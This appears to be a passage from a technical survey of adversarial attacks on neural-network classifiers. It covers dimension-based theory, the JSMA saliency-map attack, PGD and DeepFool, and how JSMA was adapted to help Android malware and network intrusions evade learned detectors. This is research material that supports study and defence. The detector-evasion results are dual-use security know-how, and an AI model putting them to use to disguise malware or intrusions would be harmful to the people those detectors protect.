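In the small model, a perturbation restricted to a random plane (m = 2) typically needs a length of 1.67. Fawzi and colleagues bound the error of this estimate for linear classifiers. When there are two classes and m is at least 250, the squared length is between 0.8 and 1.3 times the predicted value with at least 90% probability. The range is much wider for m = 1, because a single random direction can be nearly parallel to the decision boundary.

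For a curved boundary, the law also requires the curvature to be small. A perturbation in a random subspace has length √(d/m)·r but advances only r towards the boundary, so most of its movement is sideways. Over that sideways distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about (d/m)·r²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/m)·r. The theorem therefore requires R to be at least 5(d/m)·r, and more when m is small. Here R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, at the point where the fit is tightest. Under this condition, the length stays between 0.875 times the lower linear bound and 1.45 times the upper one.

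The condition fails where the boundaries with two different classes meet at a sharp corner, so Fawzi and colleagues impose it on each pair of classes separately and leave out classes whose boundary is far away. It is also very hard to meet for pure noise (m = 1), which on ImageNet would require the radius to exceed r by a factor of at least 750,000. Fawzi and colleagues' rough estimate of curvature, from two-dimensional slices, satisfied the condition only down to about m = d/1000. Franceschi and colleagues need a weaker assumption, that the boundary near the input lies between two parallel planes. This also allows the small kinks that many networks have because they are piecewise linear.

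To test the law, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation in a random subspace and in the whole input space, on 1,000 samples for each network. The table gives the measured ratio of the two lengths divided by the predicted √(d/m). LeNet is a small convolutional network, and VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger ones.

| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
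| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is close. The spread on MNIST is larger because d/100 is only about 8 dimensions there. Both lengths are upper bounds found by a method similar to DeepFool, so some of its errors may cancel in the ratio. The measurements stop at m = d/100, where the predicted factor is 10, but for pure noise on ImageNet it is about 400. Franceschi and colleagues tested the pure-noise case with noise confined to nearly white pixels. On 30,000 ImageNet images, the noise length at which VGG-19 changed its label in 15% of draws was mostly between half and twice √d·r. It was larger for some images with many white pixels, perhaps because these pixels often belong to the background and the boundary's direction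 is then not random relative to them.

### A little search is enough

Because of the square root, an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see in a photograph. On ImageNet, 1% is about 1,500 dimensions, so the attacker still has many directions to search. Fawzi and colleagues hid a message in an image by searching among combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and scales. These combinations formed a subspace with one dimension for every 228 inputs, and in it they found an invisible change that made the network label the image a pineapple. The directions were not random, so the example goes slightly beyond the theorem.

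*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) measured success rates instead of minimum lengths. It ran projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps within a fixed budget ε, inside random m-dimensional subspaces of the d-dimensional inputs from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under L2, the success rate depended on ε·√(m/d), as the law predicts. Under L∞, it depended on ε·m/d. If the attacker controls a random m of the d pixels, the L1 norm of the gradient over those pixels is about m/d of the total, so an attacker who controls 1% of the pixels needs changes about 100 times as large. With ε fixed, success fell clearly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

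Some subspaces are more dangerous than random ones. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a subspace built from the gradients of many images can capture much more of a new image's gradient than the √(m/d) captured by a random subspace, if gradients tend to share directions. This helps explain the universal perturbations of Khrulkov and Oseledets. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes such a subspace from the network's weights. Removing the part of each perturbation inside this subspace reduced attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while doing the same with a random subspace of equal dimension reduced it only to 25.42%.

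To first order, very few independent directions can change the classification. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that the smallest adversarial perturbation, a multiple of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. With ten classes, flat boundaries and no box constraint, a greedy search for perpendicular directions that reach a boundary would end after nine, because a perturbation perpendicular to all nine would run parallel to every boundary.

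Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, ran this search on 100 CIFAR-10 images and continued it to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions, so it must curve. Direct measurements confirmed this and showed notably more curvature in the subspaces the search had found than in random ones. Treating the boundary as flat is therefore a good approximation for random noise, but a less accurate one for an attacker who keeps searching.

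### Small perturbations in networks with random weights

The √d law concerns only the ratio between two lengths, so a network could satisfy it and still have a large r if it tolerated enormous amounts of noise. Several theorems show that r is small in networks with random weights, as they have before training.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

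f(x) = (1/√k) · Σₗ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x)

where k is the number of neurons, each wₗ is a random weight vector of length about 1, each aₗ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function, the non-linear step in each neuron. The sign of f(x) gives the class. The input has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size.

The proof rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The output f(x) is at most about 1 in size, because the random signs aₗ make most of the sum cancel. The gradient also has a length of about 1. And the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, so on that scale the network is almost linear. A single gradient step of constant length is then enough to change the sign of f. Relative to the input, its size is

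‖δ‖ / ‖x‖ ≈ 1/√d

which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Bubeck and colleagues present this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

The theorem covers smooth activation functions if the number of neurons grows more slowly than exponentially in d. It also covers ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but only if the number of neurons is somewhat larger than d. For ReLU, the same perturbation can work for every input. In 2020, Daniely and Shacham had proved a similar result for attacks that take many gradient steps on deeper networks whose layers become narrower. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) later removed the restrictions on width.

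All these networks are fully connected, whereas image classifiers are usually convolutional and apply the same weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, extended the results to convolutional networks with a geometric argument. If the activation functions are odd, so that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, then exactly half of the rotated versions of an input fall on each side of the boundary (ignoring ties). In many dimensions, almost every rotated version lies close to any set that contains half of them, so the original input probably has a rotated version nearby with the opposite label. This result requires only the first layer to be random. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth in which all layers are random.

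The argument guarantees a perturbation with a relative size of about 1/√c or less, where c is the number of channels (the values stored at each position), but it gives no way to find that perturbation. A colour image has only three channels, so the bound is of little use for raw photographs.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* improves on both points. It proves that one gradient step of constant length changes the label with at least 95% probability. If most inputs are well away from zero, the step's size relative to the input is about 1/√d, where d is again the total number of inputs. For the core of the proof, suppose the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length then stays at least 2C/3, so following it for that distance moves the output by at least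 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. The theorem requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The number of channels, including input channels, must also grow at least with the logarithm of the number of positions.

None of these theorems determines what happens after training. A random network's output is close to zero because its terms cancel, so nothing keeps its boundary away from any particular image. Training pushes the correct logit above the others and may also enlarge the gradient, and r depends on the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient's size. In Jakubovitz and Giryes's DeepFool measurements, the perturbation divided by the length of the image was almost six times 1/√d for their undefended MNIST network and about two thirds of 1/√d for their undefended CIFAR-10 network. This comparison is rough because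 the theorems don't specify the constants, so it shows only that trained networks can fall above or below the random-network scale.

### Does high dimension make them inevitable?

A more ambitious group of theorems applies to every classifier, trained or not. One by Shafahi and colleagues assumes that the images of a class are spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values. If no class region fills more than half the cube, a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with a probability of at least

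1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If U stays bounded, a fixed ε suffices for almost every image, however many pixels there are.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using photographs of seeds and of food, and AI-generated images. Real classes occupied a tiny part of the cube, and their share shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. U then becomes so large that the bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

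They also trained 192 networks on the same images at different resolutions, and adversarial examples still became easier to construct as resolution rose. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of 5.6 between 64 and 400 pixels per side. The number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the perturbation's L2 norm rose 2.6 times while that of the images rose about sixfold. The perturbation therefore shrank relative to the image, but more slowly than 1/√d. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

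### Predictive but fragile features

A rival explanation is that the cause lies in what networks learn from their data. Fawzi and colleagues gave a simple example in 2015. Images in one class contain a vertical line, and images in the other contain a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* in the first class and darker by *a* in the second. A linear classifier can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels, but shifting every pixel by slightly more than *a* changes its answer, and *a* can be arbitrarily small. No other linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, and fooling it requires a visible change to the line.

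The brightness cue does predict the label, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using it. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary image data contain many such non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but are easily disrupted by small perturbations. On this view, adversarial examples arise because the classifier has correctly learned cues that people do not notice. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tests part of this account on synthetic data in which the researchers chose which features were robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones. This supports the proposed mechanism but cannot show how much of the vulnerability on real photographs comes from such features.

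Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap makes features interfere, so an attacker can change one by slightly changing many unrelated ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds superposition sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and treats it as a complement to the other explanations.

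Networks with random weights have learned no features but are still vulnerable, so fragile features cannot be the only cause. But the theorems about random weights cannot explain the large effect of training. Paiton and colleagues compared networks and found that the boundary's distance and curvature depended far more on the training method than on the architecture or test accuracy. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the inputs and made it flatter.

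## The saliency map attack, which changes few inputs

The saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the Jacobian to choose a few inputs to change. It changes two at a time and recomputes the Jacobian before choosing the next two, because the derivatives of a real network change as its inputs change. If the network were linear, an attacker could choose the best inputs from a single Jacobian.

Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the "forward derivative" because they compute it layer by layer from input to output. For an image classifier, backpropagation gives the same matrix in far fewer passes.

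"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" introduces the idea with a tiny two-input network that has learned logical AND, so its output should be close to 1 only if both inputs round to 1. At the input (1, 0.37) its output is 0.11, which is correct. At (1, 0.43) the right answer is still 0, but the output is 0.95. The derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike in this region and is small wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker who knows the derivatives can therefore concentrate on the few places where a small change has a large effect.

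### How the attack chooses inputs

To reach the target class t, the attacker wants the target logit to rise and the other logits to fall. For each input i, two numbers summarise its column of the Jacobian:

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ and βᵢ = Σ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ, summed over all classes k other than t

The score for raising input i is

S(i) = αᵢ · |βᵢ| if αᵢ > 0 and βᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise

The list of scores for all inputs is the saliency map, a name borrowed from a method for visualising which pixels influence a classifier.

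Very few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs instead. For inputs p and q, they add the derivatives before applying the conditions:

S(p, q) = (αₚ + α_q) · |βₚ + β_q| if the first sum is positive and the second negative, and 0 otherwise

In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Alone, the first fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second fails because it slightly lowers the target. Their sums are α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair qualifies, with a score of about 26.6.

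The attack then runs as a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Score every pair of inputs that is still in the search.
3. Change both inputs of the best pair by θ, within the valid range.
4. Remove an input from the search once it reaches 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the network outputs the target class, if the number of changed inputs reaches a cap, or if no pair qualifies. Otherwise return to step 1.

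Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1, so the attack raises each chosen pixel to full brightness in one step and then permanently removes it from the search. A second version darkens pixels instead, using θ = −1 and reversing both conditions, so that α must be negative and β positive.

### A failure on the small model

In the model with four inputs, input 2 has the largest target derivative, but its β is 2, so the attack rejects it as a single input. The results for the pairs are as follows.

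| Pair | α | β | Score | Reduction of the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | −1 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | −5 | 20 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

JSMA sets inputs 1 and 4 to 1. The source logit falls to 6 and the target logit rises to 5, so the source still leads by 1. The only remaining pair, 2 and 3, does not qualify because its β is positive, so the attack fails. Setting inputs 1 and 2 to 1 instead would have succeeded in one step, with a source logit of 7 and a target logit of 8.

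The score favors the wrong pair here for two reasons. Input 4 lowers the third class by 2, which counts in full toward β even though the third class was never going to beat the target class. The score also multiplies α by β, while the gap depends on a sum. Even if β counted only the source class, inputs 1 and 4 would score 4 × 2 = 8 and inputs 1 and 2 would score 7 × 1 = 7, so the attack would still choose the wrong pair.

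The score can even be positive for a change that widens the gap between the source and target logits. Suppose raising some input adds 1 to the target logit and 5 to the source logit, and lowers the logits of several unlikely classes by 10 in total. Its β is −5 and its score is 5, but the gap grows by 4.

The search never undoes a choice, even a bad first step. An image has many more pairs of inputs to choose from than this model does, so a poor choice there usually makes the attack change a few extra pixels rather than fail.

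### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a LeNet network trained on MNIST to a test accuracy of 99.41%. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could brighten at most 14.5% of the pixels. It changed two pixels per step, so it could take at most 56 steps and change 112 pixels.

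The saliency map attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. It changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784, in successful attempts and 4.44% in all attempts. The success rates on the three sets of images were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so it made little difference whether the network had trained on an image. Raising the cap on changed pixels further hardly increased the success rate.

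These perturbations are small only in L0 size. Turning 32 pixels from black to white gives the largest possible L∞ size and an L2 size of about 5.7.

Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changing an average of 3.62% of the pixels. The lower average covers only the successes, so it doesn't mean that darkening is more efficient. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. The box constraint is probably another reason, since most of an MNIST image is already black and can't be darkened further.

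Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The difficulty of those two targets fits an attack that can only add ink, because a 1 or a 7 contains little of it. Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that harder cases needed more changes to leave the original class, but about the same number after that to reach the target.

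The "adversarial distance" was meant to let a defender predict which images are vulnerable before anyone attacks them. It is the share of pairs that do not qualify at the first step. Averaged over images, it showed roughly the same pattern of easy and hard digit pairs as the attack itself. It is incomplete as a measure for single images because it ignores how far ahead the source class is. In the small model, three of the six pairs qualify, so the adversarial distance is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the source logit were 80 instead of 8.

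Training on adversarial images from the attack made the model slightly harder to fool. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 of these images to the training set, the attack's success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of pixels it changed rose by 37.5%.

### Can people still read the digits?

An altered 3 that looks like an 8 to everyone would not be an adversarial example, so Papernot and colleagues showed images to 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

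| Images shown | Participants | Images | Judged to be a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 222 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Varying number of pixels, θ = 1 | 184 | 1,707 | 95% | 90% |
| Varying θ | 203 | 5,355 | 96% | 95% |

The percentages in the second row apply to images with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, which is the 112 pixels that the cap allows. When more pixels were changed, 71% of answers named the right digit. In the third experiment, accuracy was about the same as for unaltered images when θ was between −0.7 and 0.7, and fell to about 90% at −1 and 1. The three groups add up to 461, so some people presumably took part in more than one experiment.

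The study supports the claim that people can still read most of the altered digits. Papernot and colleagues also write that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but they did not test this, since nobody asked the participants whether an image looked tampered with. White specks on a black background are easy to see. They are also easy to measure. In the same paper, the summed squared difference between neighbouring pixels was always higher in adversarial images than in ordinary ones.

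### The cost of searching pairs

Finding the derivatives takes little computation, because two backward passes give every α and β. But the attack must then compare all pairs of inputs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs.

An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of inputs, few enough to score quickly. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per adversarial image, and Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, made nine in two seconds on a laptop. The 268,203 inputs of Inception v3 form about 36 billion pairs, which the attack has to score again at every step. Carlini and Wagner estimated 2³⁶ operations per step, or about 69 billion, which matches counting each pair in both orders. When they scored single inputs instead, the success rate fell so sharply that they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet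 image.

Larger groups would give the attack more ways to use one input to offset another's flaws, but searching them would take much more computation. Even a small MNIST image has about 80 million groups of three pixels.

### Dropping the fixed target and direction

Before JSMA starts, the attacker must choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels, and either choice can be bad for a given image. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, remove both choices in two stages.

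Their non-targeted version applies the score to the correct class and reverses the conditions, so it looks for pairs that lower the correct class and raise the others. It stops as soon as the label changes.

Maximal JSMA also chooses whether to increase or decrease the pixels at each step. It computes α and β for every pair of pixels and every class, including the correct one, and accepts any pair for which the two have opposite signs. It then picks the pair and class for which the product of α and β is largest in absolute value. The attack moves both pixels in the direction that raises the class's score if the class is wrong, or lowers it if the class is correct. Since a pixel could go up in one step and down in the next, the attack records the direction in which it last moved each pixel and drops a pixel from the search when that direction reverses.

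Wiyatno and Xu attacked every correctly classified test image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. With θ = 1 and no cap, Maximal JSMA succeeded on at least 99.9% of images and changed an average of 15 to 19 inputs.

Smaller steps make the perturbation fainter but spread it over more inputs. With θ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any input, the average number of changed inputs on MNIST rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the L2 size fell from 3.04 to 1.71. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 17.4 to 23.3 and the L2 size fell from 2.16 to 0.54. The success rate dropped slightly, to about 98% on both. Papernot and colleagues' choice of θ = 1 therefore makes sense only for an attacker who mainly wants to minimize the L0 size.

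Maximal JSMA's extra freedom does not fix the score. On the small model, it also starts with inputs 1 and 4, and then finds no qualifying pair.

### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues write their formulas with the softmax probabilities F, but their program differentiates the logits Z. They explain that the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which make the saliency map less accurate. In a later paper on defensive distillation, they used the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner therefore distinguish JSMA-Z, which uses logits, from JSMA-F, which uses probabilities.

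The search is simpler with probabilities than with logits. Probabilities sum to 1, so any increase in the target's probability lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount. β therefore equals −α, and the score becomes α². The second condition is then redundant, and the best pair is the two inputs that raise the target's probability fastest. A program could find them by sorting the inputs, without comparing pairs. The attack needs pairs, and the computation to search them, only when it uses logits.

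On the small model, the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to the four inputs are about 0.0045, 0.0027, 0 and 0.0009. JSMA-F therefore chooses inputs 1 and 2 and succeeds at once. The third class has a probability of only 0.0003, so it has almost no influence on the choice.

Combey and colleagues give an example with more classes, in which a network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 to three classes and 0 to all the others. The attacker wants the network to predict the second class, and only the first class has a higher probability. JSMA-Z still gives the same weight to every class other than the target, including those whose probability is already 0. Combey and colleagues' weighted and Taylor versions of JSMA keep the logits but multiply each class's derivative by its probability.

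Wiyatno and Xu compared the two versions on networks they had trained to copy the outputs of ordinary networks. This training hardly changed how vulnerable the networks were. For each image, they counted only the target class that took the fewest steps. The table gives the average number of inputs changed.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, brightening, probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
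| Targeted, brightening, logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Targeted, darkening, probabilities | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| Targeted, darkening, logits | 44.5 | 88.5 | 54.3 |
| Non-targeted, brightening, probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Non-targeted, brightening, logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal, probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Maximal, logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

In the targeted attacks, the logit version changed between 2.5 and 3 times as many inputs. The difference was much smaller in the non-targeted attacks, probably because one factor of their score depends only on the correct class. In a targeted attack on ten classes, the correct class contributes only one of the nine terms in β, and the other eight can outweigh it.

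The table also shows that darkening is not always the weaker method, since with probabilities it succeeded on every image and changed slightly fewer MNIST pixels than brightening did. Papernot and colleagues' success rate of 64.7% came from a harder test, which capped the number of changed pixels and counted all nine targets. Maximal JSMA beat the targeted attack only on MNIST, but it needs one run per image, whereas the targeted figures are the best of nine runs, one for each wrong class.

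In Carlini and Wagner's tests, however, neither version was consistently better. For a random target class, JSMA-F changed fewer inputs than JSMA-Z on MNIST (45 against 56) but many more on CIFAR-10 (110 against 58). One weakness of using the probabilities is that their derivatives shrink as the network becomes more confident. On networks trained with defensive distillation, the derivatives are so small that a computer rounds them to zero.

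### Malware, where every change is an edit

For images, it is debatable whether the number of changed pixels matters, since a faint change to every pixel is often harder to see than a large change to a few. Other kinds of data don't allow faint changes. An Android app either requests access to the camera or doesn't, and each feature an attacker changes requires an edit to the program, which still has to run.

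In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted JSMA to malware classification. They trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. A list of 545,333 zeros and ones records each app's features, such as the permissions it requests, the hardware it uses and the web addresses it contains. Most entries are 0, and the average malicious app has 62 of these features.

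The attack is simpler when the only classes are malicious and benign. It differentiates the probability of "benign", adds the absent feature with the largest positive derivative, and repeats. It doesn't need to consider features in pairs, because any change that makes "benign" more likely makes "malicious" less likely by the same amount.

Most of the work went into deciding which changes to allow. As with PDF files, the attack may only add features, because removing one could break the app. It may add them only to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Adding an entry there takes one line and does not interfere with what the app does, while editing the program code takes care. This leaves about 234,000 features to choose from. Grosse and colleagues also capped additions at 20, so that an app of average size would still have an ordinary number of features.

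Under these rules, the attack disguised between 35% and 84% of the malware that a network had previously caught, depending on the network, and most results were between 60% and 80%. For the main design, with two layers of 200 neurons, the attack disguised 63% to 78%, adding an average of 11 to 15 features. Restricting the detector to manifest features raised the attack's success rate to as much as 99%, presumably because the detector no longer used any feature that the attacker was not allowed to change.

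The success rate depends heavily on the data and the detector. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) repeated the attack with up to 25 additions. The attack evaded detection for 33% of samples in a version of DREBIN and for all samples in another set of Android apps. The ban on editing code was mainly for convenience, and *Android HIV* (2018) got around it by inserting code that contains the desired features but never runs.

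### Which changes to network traffic are valid?

Network intrusion detectors classify connections from a few dozen measurements, such as the protocol, the service and the number of bytes sent. The rules for valid changes are harder to state than for apps, because the measurements depend on one another. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) lists several kinds of invalid change. A port number cannot be negative. Some services exist only under one protocol, so changing the service alone can produce an impossible combination. An attacker also cannot control certain measurements, such as a packet's round-trip time.

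They chose JSMA for this problem because it changes few features, and because people don't look at network records the way they look at images. Their version can raise or lower each feature and repairs conflicts after each change. For example, if it switches the service of a UDP connection to FTP, which requires TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets all non-TCP features to zero. It learns from the training data which combinations are allowed.

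In each attack category of NSL-KDD, a standard set of labelled connections, this attack made 99% to 100% of the connections it was tried on look benign, changing about four of 123 inputs on average. It very often set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because nearly all IRC connections in the data were benign. However, the detector was weak even before the attack. It misclassified 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test connections as benign, so the attack had to disguise only the remaining 3,884.

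A more serious doubt is whether a disguised attack would still work. A combination of features that occurs in the data describes a possible connection, but that connection may not do what the attacker intended. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) sets stricter rules for the same data. It forbids any change to the protocol, service or connection flag, on the grounds that the traffic would stop functioning. It allows the other features only to increase, since an attacker can pad a connection with empty packets but cannot safely remove content. These rules leave only 29 features open to change and rule out switching the service to IRC. Sheatsley and colleagues did test tighter limits, and about half of the attempts still succeeded when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features.

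Changing few features helps with validity but does not guarantee it. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on intrusion detectors, an attack like JSMA preserves the relations among the features it leaves alone, but can give the features it changes values that are incompatible with the rest. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises earlier JSMA studies for not showing that their altered traffic was realistic.

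Other attacks share this problem. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data, 13 of which adapt methods designed for images. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an image attack run on network records without constraints changed entries that should have been 0 or 1 to values as high as 247,739. No real connection could produce such a record, so a detector's mistake on it is little evidence about the detector's security.

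## Iterated gradient steps and DeepFool

Like JSMA, attacks that change every pixel slightly work better if they recompute the derivatives along the way.

Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes. The original input is (0, 0), and the logit gap is

gap = 2 − x₁ − x₂ − x₂²

At (0, 0), raising either input closes the gap at a rate of 1, so an attacker who spends an L2 budget of 1 on a single step moves to (0.71, 0.71). The gap there is still 0.09, so the attack fails. If the attacker instead takes two steps of length 0.5, the first ends at (0.35, 0.35), where the rate is still 1 for input 1 but 1.71 for input 2. The second step therefore raises input 2 more than input 1 and ends at (0.61, 0.78), which is within the budget. The gap is now −0.01, so the label changes.

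### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied this idea to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Their basic iterative method starts at x⁰ = x and repeats

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ + α · sign(∇L(xᵏ, y)))

where α is the step size and "clip" moves each pixel back to within ε of its original value and into the valid range. On the 0 to 255 brightness scale they used α = 1 and took ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. For ε = 8 this gives 10 steps, so a pixel can reach the edge of its permitted range with two steps to spare.

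They compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but larger budgets barely lowered it further until ε reached 32. The iterative method fooled the network more often at every budget below 48, and its finer perturbations left the images recognisable. FGSM brought accuracy close to zero at ε = 128, but people could not recognise those images either.

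### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised the version that most researchers now use, projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a random point within the budget ε around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α in the best direction for the chosen measure, which is the sign of the gradient for L∞ and the rescaled gradient for L2.
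4. If the step has left the permitted region, move to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection. For L∞ it means clipping each pixel, and for L2 it means shrinking δ to length ε.
5. Return to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete.

The basic iterative method is the L∞ version of projected gradient descent without the random start. Biggio and colleagues had already combined gradient steps with a projection in their 2013 attack on PDF malware detectors.

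PGD is a fixed-budget attack, meaning that the attacker chooses ε in advance. The loss does not depend on the size of δ, so the perturbation usually uses most of the budget even when a much smaller one would fool the model. To measure how accuracy falls as the budget grows, a researcher has to run the attack again for each ε.

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples and then attacked them. Their MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, classified 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 PGD steps of 0.01. With 100 steps and 20 random restarts, accuracy fell to 89.3%. The extra steps may help the attack partly because 40 steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.4, which is too little to move its perturbation from −0.3 to +0.3. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20.

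These results show the limits of relying on a single gradient. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* that first-order effects dominate in attacks with ε up to 8/255. This is a reasonable approximation, but at ε = 8/255, recomputing the gradient lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by another ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues even found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image.

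The loss has many local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor ones. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients. This was nearly right for their own networks, since a much more elaborate test in 2020 lowered the reported accuracy by only 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on MNIST. It was badly wrong for some other networks, for reasons that involve the loss and the step size.

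### DeepFool

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, so it needs no budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat every decision boundary as flat and step to the nearest one. If s is the source class, each iteration does the following:

1. For every other class k, compute the logit difference Zₛ − Zₖ and the row difference wₖ = Jₖ − Jₛ at the current point.
2. Estimate the distance to each boundary as (Zₛ − Zₖ) / ‖wₖ‖₂.
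3. Choose the class with the smallest distance and add the step r = (Zₛ − Zₖ) · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂².
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 1.

A step can land exactly on the boundary, where two classes tie, so DeepFool ends by multiplying the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

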